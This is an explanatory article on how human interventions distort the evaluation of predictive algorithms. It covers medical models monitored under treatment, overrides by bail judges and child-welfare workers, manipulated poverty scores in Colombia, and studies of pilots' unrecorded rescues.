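For example, an untreated patient with an expected risk of 30% scores 0.7 if she has the complication and −0.3 if she doesn't, so scores average zero when the expected risk is correct. If the risk rises to 45%, the total grows by an average of 0.15 per patient and reaches about 15 after 100 patients. If the risk had stayed at 30%, the total would typically be within about 5 of zero.

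In simulations, the chart gave too many false alarms when the initial group was small, but the false alarm rate approached the 10% target as the group grew. Retraining the model during monitoring delayed the alarms. After a large change in risk, the median delay was 80 patients longer than without retraining. After a small change, retraining often fixed the model before the chart could detect a problem.

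### What happens when doctors trust the model too much

Feng and colleagues also simulated three levels of trust. At the lowest level, treatment did not depend on the prediction. At the middle level, doctors treated patients at a rate equal to their predicted risk. At the highest level, over-trust, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it.

Trust made little difference to how soon the alarm came when risks changed most for patients at the two extremes. More trust delayed the alarm much longer when the change was concentrated in patients who already had high risks, because doctors were treating the patients whose outcomes would have revealed the problem. If 200 high-risk patients arrive each month and doctors treat 95% of them, only 10 untreated patients are left to supply data for the chart. Feng and colleagues suggest warning doctors against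 over-reliance on the model, or withholding its prediction for some randomly chosen patients where that is ethical.

They then tested the chart on records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, and counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring started in mid-December 2019, with a 20% false-alarm rate. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun that May. The researchers offer three possible explanations related to the COVID-19 pandemic: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery, and the virus had affected patients' health.

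In a second run they retrained the model after every ten patients, using 40% of the data for retraining and the rest for monitoring. No alarm followed. This is only limited evidence for retraining, because monitoring in this run began in October 2020, after the apparent change. The initial data, which began in July 2019, also mixed patients from before and during the pandemic.

A larger limitation of the test is that no doctor ever saw the predictions. It shows that the chart can detect a change in real records, but not how well the chart works when doctors respond to the model. Feng and colleagues also assumed conditional exchangeability. That assumption would fail if an anaesthetist asked patients about motion sickness and gave extra drugs to those who suffered from it, but the analyst didn't have their answers.

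### When the treatment is missing from the record

The method depends on knowing which patients are untreated. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume treatment is "always clearly delineated", and they leave more complicated cases to later work. If some treatment goes unrecorded, the chart's untreated group will include treated patients. The next table shows three ways this could go wrong, again with a drug that halves the risk and no record of who gets it.

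| What happens | Untreated risk | Patients given the drug | Rate on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors start using the drug | Stays at 30% | 0%, then 60% | 30%, then 21% |
| Patients get sicker and doctors start using the drug | 30%, then 43% | 0%, then 60% | 30% throughout |
| Patients get sicker and doctors carry on as before | 30%, then 40% | 60% throughout | 21%, then 28% |

In the first row, the chart signals a problem even though the model is still correct. In the second, the model now underestimates the untreated risk by 13 points, but the chart stays flat. In the third, the chart shows a rise of seven points when the true rise is ten.

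The third row also shows why the second condition doesn't solve the problem. Doctors' habits stay constant, but the gap between the true and recorded rates grows from 9 points to 12 because the drug removes a share of the risk instead of a fixed number of points.

The definition of treatment in the nausea study could cause a similar error. The study counted patients who received one anti-nausea drug as untreated, along with those who received none. If anaesthetists began giving one drug to patients who would previously have had none, fewer "untreated" patients would vomit, and the chart would show a change in the model's calibration. The department changed its use of these drugs during the pandemic, but it is unclear from the published account whether it changed in this way.

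Some treatment would be hard to count under any definition. A nurse who sees a high score might move the patient to a bed near her station and check on him every half hour. This may well prevent an emergency, but it probably won't appear in the data as treatment.

### Choosing what to monitor

A hospital could monitor more than calibration among untreated patients. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared several monitoring designs for a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, the doctor either books a follow-up appointment within five days or discharges the patient without one. They renamed the problem "interfering medical interventions" because the predictions do not strictly confound the link between treatment and outcome.

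A naive design ignores the appointments and counts how many predictions come true. If the appointments work, fewer patients will return than the model predicted, and its warnings will look less accurate than they are. The other designs each check one of three things.

| What the design checks | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| How often predictions are right overall | Easy to interpret | Can miss a problem in a small group |
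| How often they are right in each chosen group | Finds problems in those groups | Needs more initial data, and the right groups |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any group | Needs no estimate of how often doctors treat | Hard to interpret, and a model that was never well calibrated can trigger it |

The first two rely on weighting. If a patient had a one in ten chance of getting an appointment and got one, she counts ten times, once for herself and nine times for similar patients who didn't. Weighting fails when doctors follow the model so closely that some kinds of patient always or never get an appointment.

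Feng and colleagues simulated each of the three checks with two sources of data, one in which doctors chose who got an appointment and one in which patients were chosen at random. They tested these six designs and the naive one in 12 scenarios where the model's accuracy dropped partway through. The naive design was the fastest when accuracy dropped for everyone, but only because the appointments had already made the model look inaccurate. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. The check for extreme predictions was consistently the best at detecting a real drop. Choosing patients at random helped only when the drop affected those who got appointments, because more patients got them than when doctors chose. It slowed detection when the drop affected those without appointments.

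For this model, they consider it reasonable to check for extreme predictions using doctors' ordinary decisions, so the hospital would not need to run an experiment. But this again assumes conditional exchangeability, and all six designs need a record of who got an appointment. If a ward clerk phoned worried patients at home, those calls would distort the results of all six.

### Asthma and pneumonia

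Treatment can distort a model before any doctor uses it. The best-known case comes from a 1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues retold it in 2015. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk.

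Suppose 20% of asthma patients would have died with ordinary care, but intensive care reduced this to 5%, while 10% of other patients died. A model trained on these outcomes would correctly predict that asthma patients have a lower risk of death under existing practice. But if a hospital used the model to decide who could safely go home, it would send home the patients who most need intensive care, and their risk would rise to 20%. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal this danger, because its predictions would match those records.

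The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. They had found the asthma rule in a simpler model whose rules they could read, and worried that the network had learned the same rule and others that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that shows the effect of each factor as a graph. It also learned the asthma pattern, but a doctor could see and remove it. Someone still has to recognise that a pattern is wrong, which is easy for asthma and would be harder for an obscure blood test.

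### Accurate predictions that harm patients

If a hospital does act on a model like this, monitoring may count the resulting harm as a success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would benefit are no longer treated and die sooner, as the model predicted.

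Most studies of medical models report the *AUC*, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. For a model that predicts heart attacks, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has one was scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Scoring patients at random would give an AUC of about 0.5. The table gives invented figures for the radiotherapy case and for a preventive drug that a hospital has started offering to patients at high risk of a heart attack. Each example has two groups of equal size.

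| | Before doctors use the model | After | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy: share alive at six months | Slow-growing 70%, fast-growing 50% | Slow-growing 70%, fast-growing 30% | Rises from 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Preventive drug: share with a heart attack | Low-risk 10%, high-risk 30% | Low-risk 10%, high-risk 15% | Falls from 0.66 to 0.56 |

The radiotherapy model causes 20 extra deaths per 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, yet its AUC improves. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. The heart-attack model is beneficial but *self-defeating*: it halves the risk for the patients who need it most, which worsens its AUC, so a hospital that judged models by their AUC would withdraw it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect could help explain evaluations such as a 2021 study by Wong and colleagues, which found that a widely used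 commercial sepsis model ranked patients poorly. The sepsis model may simply be poor, though, and Van Amsterdam's team offers no evidence about which explanation is right.

A rise in AUC can mean that using a model helped patients or harmed them, depending on how doctors treated patients before. Suppose doctors start to treat only high-risk patients and the AUC goes up. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, using the model did harm if doctors previously treated nobody, and good if they previously treated everyone. A hospital without a record of its earlier practice cannot tell whether the model helped or harmed its patients.

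Checking calibration would expose the radiotherapy problem, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either it didn't change their decisions or it changed them only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. So poor calibration can be a sign that a model is useful. If the hospital recalibrated the radiotherapy model to 30%, the predictions would be accurate again, but the patients would still go untreated.

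These results come from a deliberately simple setting, in which one yes-or-no feature determines the prediction and doctors previously treated everyone or no one. In numerical experiments, harmful self-fulfilling prophecies occurred without extreme treatment effects. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues do not identify a real model that has harmed patients in this way. Their closest example is the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend tracking patients' outcomes and doctors' treatment decisions, and ideally running a trial in which only some doctors, chosen at random, have access to the model.

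More recent research looks for ways to tell whether a model is affecting its own results. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, a method that aims to distinguish changes the model caused from changes that came from outside. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test that intervenes on a set number of cases and returns a yes or no, and suggests repeating it because the answer may change over time. The analyst in the first example would have learned from a yes that she should not recalibrate, but she still would not have known that the untreated risk was 30%.

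### The FDA's position on monitoring

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has no final guidance on this problem. Its main text on the subject is a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which would not bind manufacturers even in its final form. According to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, manufacturers would submit plans for detecting changes in a model's performance and monitoring possible causes, such as shifts in the input data. The head of the FDA's device centre said the agency was still considering comments on the draft, MedTech Dive reported. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that guidance on AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

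Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticised earlier FDA principles and a European Medicines Agency paper for focusing on predictive performance. The criticism also largely applies to the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), in which the agency asked manufacturers and hospitals how they detect declining performance and how "clinical usage patterns and user interactions" affect it. A respondent could have raised the effect of treatment in answer to that question, but the FDA did not ask about it directly. Scientists at the agency knew of the problem, since four of the six people who wrote the 2022 CUSUM paper worked there.

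The FDA also lets manufacturers get approval for some future changes in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that under a "predetermined change control plan", a manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. If a plan allowed recalibration to recent outcomes, a manufacturer could lower a prediction from 30% to 21% without further review, and might believe it was correcting an error.

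In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. The paper sets no policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). But Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. For a device that prompts treatment, this approach would be safe only if the manufacturer could find out which patients doctors treated, and those records usually belong to the hospital.

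## Overrides in courts, welfare agencies and shops

Hospitals often have no record of which patients doctors treated because of a prediction. Courts and welfare agencies can keep such a record more easily, because their software produces a recommendation and an official then enters a decision. An analyst can count the overrides and see who made them and in which kinds of case.

A reader can't tell from a log of overrides whether they were right. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a man before his trial, and the judge detains him. She may have read that he threatened a witness, which the algorithm does not take into account. She may be stricter than the algorithm's designers in every kind of case. Or she may have just heard about another defendant who stabbed someone while on release. The log entry would be the same in all three cases. Information that a decision-maker has and the algorithm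 lacks is her *private information*, even if it comes from a file that others can read. A record of reasons and outcomes, which American bank regulators used to ask for, would help, but the judge may not realise that the stabbing influenced her.

The log also misses officials who alter the inputs until the system recommends what they want, since they then have nothing to override.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

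A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to compare officials' decisions with the scores they should have seen. When someone phones the county about possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given most calls a score from 1 to 20. It uses public records to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely someone is to phone about the child again, then displays the highest score. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the screen labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

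For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool scored some families as if part of their history did not exist. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most displayed scores were correct or close, but some were much too low and others too high. The fault created a *natural experiment*, in which events outside the researchers' control vary the conditions as an experimenter would. Deliberately showing workers false scores would have been unethical. If workers had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was.

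They did not, as the figures for calls after the tool's launch show.

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| Displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Workers investigated about the same share of calls that should have been labeled mandatory even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. They did take the tool into account, though. After its launch, they investigated 71% of calls that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%.

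The investigations supported the workers' judgement. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, more than half of those whose score was too low received services, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's correct history in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so people hired later might not do as well. Because the tool displayed only a score, not its inputs, workers could compensate for the fault without discovering it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

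The researchers judged the workers mainly against the tool's corrected score, which can itself be wrong about a family. Some recalculated scores also differed because the case records had changed since the call, for example when the county identified a different adult as the perpetrator. If investigations prompted some of these changes, the workers would look more perceptive than they were, although the researchers think the changes affected scores less than the zeros did. Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They clearly corrected overestimates only in the highest range, where they still investigated most of the calls wrongly labelled mandatory.

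### Outcomes that nobody sees

The county could find out whether a family needed services only if it investigated, so the calls that workers turned down have no comparable result. Data like these have *selective labels*, meaning the outcome is known only for the option someone chose. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail. A court can observe whether a defendant returns for his hearing only if the judge releases him, so its records can show that a release was a mistake but not that a detention was.

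Comparing strict and lenient judges helps fill the gap. Suppose an algorithm gives low risk scores to 80% of defendants, and a court wants to know how many of them would miss a hearing or be arrested again if it released them all. Both events count as *misconduct*. The court assigns cases to judges at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

| Judge | Low-score defendants released | Misconduct among those released | Possible rate if all were released |
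|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 10% | 6–46% |
| Moderate | 80% | 13% | 10–30% |
| Lenient | 90% | 14.5% | 13–23% |

The low end of each range is the misconduct rate if none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and the high end is the rate if all of them would have. The lenient judge's range is the narrowest because she leaves the fewest outcomes unknown. The analyst can then extend the trend to a judge who releases everyone in this group. Misconduct rises by 1.5 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the release rate, so that judge should see a misconduct rate of about 16%.

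Another judge also releases 80% of her defendants, but she detains some with low scores and releases some with high ones. If 18% of those she releases commit misconduct, her choices are two percentage points worse than the algorithm's would have been. The comparison has to use the same release rate, or a judge could look skilled just by detaining more people.

The method requires that judges see similar defendants. This would be false if the strict judges worked nights and the police made different arrests then. The trend also has to continue beyond the most lenient judge. If the last few defendants she detains are exceptionally dangerous, 16% is too low. Finally, the judges must be pursuing the outcome the analyst measures. A judge who releases a mother so that someone can look after her children may knowingly accept a higher risk, but this would look like poor prediction in the comparison.

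### Bail judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied this method to 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city suits the method because judges work rotating shifts and the law lets them consider only the risk of misconduct. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

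On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with letting the algorithm release the same share of defendants. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had made those decisions at random. About 10% did better than the algorithm.

No one could have identified the stronger judges from an override log, because stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, over similar parts of the score range, and for defendants who looked alike in the data. The difference in their performance seems to come from how they used private information. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges became more likely to detain unrelated low-risk defendants. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more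 weight to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

These findings depend on the comparison between judges. Without it, Angelova and colleagues could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They got similar results when they extended the trend in several ways. Their estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise for a court to use in deciding which ones to trust.

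Some research in other fields also finds that discretion makes decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees. But they also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

The bail and child-welfare results are compatible because the officials faced different problems, and someone may be good at solving one but poor at solving the other. The hotline workers were compensating for a broken calculation and could check the correct records to see when a family's history was missing. The bail algorithm was working as designed, and the judges generally made their decisions from a short report before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. To improve on the algorithm,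 they had to predict people's behaviour better than it did, with little extra information.

### Overrides in shops

Shops have selective labels too. Suppose the baker who overrode her ordering software, making 25 loaves instead of 40, sells out by noon. Her records do not show how many more customers would have bought a loaf. If she had made 55 and thrown away 20, the mistake would have been obvious. A shop that looks only at waste could easily mistake its most cautious managers for its best forecasters.

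A retailer can avoid some of this difficulty by letting managers override the software for some randomly chosen products but not others, then comparing profits. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) examined how merchants' discretion to override a data-driven tool affects profit at a car-parts retailer. They note that most firms allow such overrides because managers may have private information. Profit is a useful measure because it can include both lost sales and waste, and the experimenter doesn't need to know the reason for each override.

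An average effect on profit can still hide a skilled minority of managers, like the one among the bail judges. It could also mislead if managers without permission to override found another way to intervene. A manager who wants more brake pads could report that ten in stock are damaged, and the software would order more without an entry in the override log.

### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia's records contain evidence of altered inputs on a national scale. In the 1990s, the government began using a "Census of the Poor", known as SISBEN, to decide who could receive social benefits. Interviewers asked families about their housing, utilities, education, work and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor). Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance and, later, for other programmes. The central government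 supplied the questionnaire and software, but each municipality did its own interviews and processed the answers.

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed records of about 18 million people in urban areas, collected between 1994 and 2003. Before 1998 the number of families changed smoothly from one score to the next, with no significant break at 47. Sometime after July 1997 the government gave municipal officials the scoring formula. In 1998 a sharp drop appeared just above 47, and by 2001 its estimated size had almost doubled.

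A *bunching test* looks for a break like this. Suppose a register contains 3,900 families with scores of 45 to 47 and 2,100 with scores of 48 to 50. Living conditions don't change abruptly at 47, so the two counts should be close. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 80, and the actual difference is 1,800. The number of families whose scores were changed is less certain. It would be about 900 if their original scores were all between 48 and 50, and about 1,800 if they were all above 50.

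To find out how the scores had been changed, Camacho and Conover put the recorded answers through the formula again. Most of the recalculated scores matched the official ones, and the new scores had the same break at 47. Most of the manipulation must therefore have affected the answers, which the program then scored correctly, so a log of changes to the final score would have missed it.

Some records also showed signs of cruder methods. Four municipalities had recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not produce, all below the threshold. In another municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and identical answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker appeared on all their records. The bunching test would not detect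 these cases, because a score of 31 is too far from the threshold to add to the break.

About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97% had scores below 47, compared with about half of the people in a nationally representative survey from 1993. Officials recorded 91% of these interviews after 1997.

Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations for the break. The formula does not produce one, since scores calculated from all 16 billion or so possible combinations of answers had a smooth distribution. Colombia had a recession in 1999, but Camacho and Conover found no break when they applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003. Municipalities had not switched to interviewing mostly poorer neighbourhoods either, and doing so would have lowered scores in general without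 creating a break at exactly 47.

The evidence also points to politicians. Many people at first believed that having an interview was enough to qualify, and interviews peaked around local elections. After the formula became known, the break at 47 was larger before mayoral elections in places where the previous contest had been close. It was not related to competition in this way six to twelve months before an election or in the year before. However, the main result uses only 132 observations, and the data don't show who changed any particular answer, so families or interviewers may have altered some of them.

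By a rough calculation, three million people had their scores changed, equal to about a third of those who should have qualified. Some may have needed the help despite their original score. But the altered data would mislead anyone evaluating the insurance. Researchers often compare people just below an eligibility threshold with people just above it, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. Here, those just below might have had better political connections, which could affect their health in other ways.

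### When unrecorded overrides hide or create risk

An unrecorded override can make a system look better or worse than it is, depending partly on how good the official's private information is. When the hotline workers investigated families with wrongly low scores, they reduced the danger from the fault without fixing it. The bail judges' overrides mostly added misconduct. If nobody had recorded the overrides, an analyst would have blamed the algorithm for the extra 2.4 points.

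It also matters who is harmed by a mistake. A judge who releases someone dangerous may face public anger, while an unnecessary detention harms the defendant and never appears in the misconduct data. Recommendations can change the judge's incentives. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because judges who follow a recommendation get less blame if things go wrong.

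Elections can also reduce overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and defendants' misconduct changed little. Someone reading only the log would see fewer overrides and might think the judges had come to trust the algorithm. In Colombia, a mayor's party could gain votes by lowering people's scores while the public budget paid for the benefits, so local politicians had little reason to correct the data.

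Retraining can build the effects of overrides into an algorithm. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, and judges detain 40 of them because of warnings in their files that the algorithm does not use. Of the 60 they release, 6 commit misconduct, but 16 of the 40 detained would have done so if released. If the court retrains the algorithm only on the released defendants, it will predict a risk of 10% for everyone with that score. If the court then lets the algorithm decide alone and it releases them all, the actual rate will be 22%. If the judges had chosen whom to detain at random, the prediction would have been correct on average. The retrained model's error can be larger when the judges' unrecorded reasons are better predictors of misconduct.

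*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes inferring what experts know from the decisions they make consistently, and adding that to the training data. This makes sense if the consistency comes from expertise. But the weaker bail judges consistently gave too much weight to some facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state, and a model trained on their decisions could learn to do the same.

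Altered inputs are harder to correct because they look like ordinary data. A model trained on the Colombian records to predict poverty could learn from 45,000 nearly identical false records. For its second census, which began in 2003, the government introduced a new questionnaire and kept the formula secret. Secrecy makes it harder to aim for the threshold, but it also prevents families from checking their scores. A log of edits, like the one Horizon needed, would let families check for changes to their answers and let analysts exclude suspicious records before training a model.

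## Pilots and remote vehicle operators

An autopilot makes no recommendations for a pilot to accept or reject, so pilots' interventions can't be counted the way courts can count overrides. Pilots adjust the autopilot's settings or take over for a minute and hand control back. The flight recorder stores each movement of the controls, but not which ones prevented trouble. Companies that run driverless taxis could count interventions more easily, because their cars call a control room for help, but so far they have not published their counts.

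### What observers see on ordinary flights

In a *line operational safety audit*, a trained observer who knows the job watches a crew on a normal flight and notes the threats they meet, the errors they make and how they recover. Accident databases leave out such flights because they didn't end in an accident. In 2013 a working group on cockpit automation reported to the FAA, based on observations of this kind, that crews must deal with a malfunction on 20% of flights.

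*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) is a NASA study of how pilots and controllers keep flights safe. Accidents are a tiny and unusual share of flights, so a designer who studies only accidents will learn how pilots fail, but not how often they succeed or what a machine would need to do in their place. Some designers nevertheless conclude that aircraft would be safer without pilots, because investigators have found human error in up to 80% of accidents. Uber made that case for air taxis in 2016.

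The audits also miss some of this, because observers record threats and errors and can overlook a pilot who acts early enough that no threat develops. Observers describe good work in free text, which is hard to analyse. Air traffic services in Britain and Ireland use a different survey to look for good habits, such as how controllers scan their displays, but it covers only five habits.

Crews and controllers could also report their own rescues. Holbrook and colleagues interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and 12 air traffic controllers with an average of 33 years' experience. All 12 controllers had filed safety reports, but none had written one that focused on what someone did well. In group discussions, they said that adapting to routine trouble was "what they get paid to do". They thought colleagues might hesitate to report anything less than an extraordinary feat, such as talking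 a novice pilot down through clouds. The forms don't encourage such reports either. NASA's reporting system has 14 categories for what went wrong and 17 for the main problem, but only four for what the controller did about it.

The evidence for this cultural barrier comes from the controllers, although the report's summary attributes the barrier to operators in general. Ten of the 12 controllers estimated that they adapted to unexpected events at least once in every session at their position. The researchers had opened the day with a presentation on the value of such behaviour, which may have encouraged high estimates.

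### Flight recordings without reasons

Recordings can cover flights with no observer aboard. Airports publish arrival procedures that set an aircraft's route, height and speed as it descends. Holbrook and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports. It checked whether each aircraft stayed within a mile of the route and 300 feet of the required heights, and only 12.4% fully complied.

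The tracks show that the other 87.6% of flights left the published path but not why, so that figure is not a count of rescues by crews. Some crews may have been avoiding storms, and controllers may have moved other aircraft to fit in more traffic. An engineer who designed an automated pilot to follow the published procedures exactly would still be planning for a kind of arrival that happens on about one flight in eight.

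Holbrook and colleagues then searched directly for problems that pilots had averted. Airlines flag flights that are going too fast as they descend through 1,000 feet, because this can lead to an unstable approach. The researchers used recordings of 500 flagged flights and 500 others, and trained a program on half of them using 60 measurements from each flight. The program continuously scored how likely a flight was to be flagged. They then looked for unflagged flights whose score rose and then fell, which could mean that the pilot had stepped in.

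They present two such flights. On one, someone lowered the target speed, the nose came up slightly and the aircraft slowed. On the other, the aircraft was descending unusually fast and gaining speed until the pilot slowed the descent.

A high score doesn't mean that the flight would otherwise have been flagged. Half of the flights in the sample had been flagged, presumably a far larger share than in ordinary service. If the true share is 2%, evidence that implies a 50% chance of being flagged in the balanced sample would imply only a 2% chance in ordinary service, and evidence that implies 90% would imply about 16%. Many of the apparent rescues would therefore have been on flights that were going to be fine.

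The program also errs in the other direction, underestimating the chance that a flight would be flagged if nobody corrected its speed, because it learned from 1,000 flights whose pilots could all make the usual corrections. A medical model trained on treated patients underestimates the untreated risk for the same reason. Holbrook and colleagues don't estimate how often pilots avert a speeding approach, and they point out that only the crew could explain why it acted.

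### 157,000 interventions for every accident

A NASA team calculates that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed. The figure appears in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of ALPA, an American pilots' union.

*The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (Holbrook and Null, 2023) gives the sources of the inputs. The 20% comes from the 2013 working group, the 80% from studies of accidents, and the number of flights from Boeing's worldwide statistics for 2007 to 2016. *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?* (Barshi, 2025), a set of NASA slides, shows the full calculation.

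| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to human intervention | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Not attributed to human intervention | 195,199,690 | 78 |
| Total | 243,999,612 | 388 |

Dividing 48,799,922 by 310 gives about 157,400. But the first number is the number of flights on which a crew managed a malfunction, and many malfunctions would not have caused an accident. A Boeing 737, for example, has three hydraulic systems, and either of the two main ones can power all the flight controls. The number of accidents pilots prevented depends almost entirely on what share of these flights would have crashed without the intervention, which nobody has measured.

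| Share of interventions that prevented an accident | Accidents prevented in ten years | Prevented for each accident involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 16 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 311 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49 | 0.16 |

The other inputs matter less. The 80% is the top of a range, and using 70% would raise the ratio to about 180,000. The 20% figure counts a flight with three malfunctions only once and leaves out storms, traffic and controllers' mistakes, so it probably understates how often crews step in. It also comes from a sample of observed flights, but the calculation applies it to every jet in the world over ten years.

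A bigger problem is that "human intervention" means managing a malfunction in the column for safe flights but making an error in the column for accidents. The rates calculated from the rows, 6.4 accidents per million flights with human intervention and 0.4 per million without, therefore don't show how pilots affect risk. Concluding that pilots make an accident 16 times as likely would be as wrong as concluding that drivers who take over on ice cause accidents. The table also omits the errors crews make on flights that land safely and the malfunctions they manage on flights that don't.

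Barshi thinks 157,000 is too low because pilots intervene in some way on every flight. He prefers 628,865 to 1, the ratio of all safe flights to all accidents. But this ratio contains no information about pilots, because a safe flight would count the same even if the aircraft had flown itself while the pilots slept.

The NASA team calls its calculation a thought exercise, and it supports their point about sampling. Investigators examined 388 accidents closely, but hardly anyone studied the tens of millions of flights on which crews managed malfunctions. The calculation doesn't show whether an airline could safely fly with fewer pilots. ALPA has an interest in readers thinking it does, because the union campaigns to keep at least two pilots in every airliner cockpit.

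### Flying with one pilot

An experiment by NASA and the FAA came closer to measuring what pilots contribute by removing one pilot from the crew. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* (Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, 2017) reports part of the results and notes that little or no data exist on how many accidents crews avert.

Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, spent two days flying a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque with various failures. Some runs had two pilots throughout. In others, one pilot rested where they couldn't see or hear the cockpit, and returned two minutes after the alert. In the rest, one pilot flew alone. A companion paper, *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, covers the loss of a generator, which can cause many other systems to fail in ways that are hard to diagnose.

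| | Two pilots | One resting at first | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic leak: pilot lost track of what the aircraft was doing | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Generator failure: crew used the correct checklist before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Generator failure: cabin lost pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Landed safely | All | All | All |

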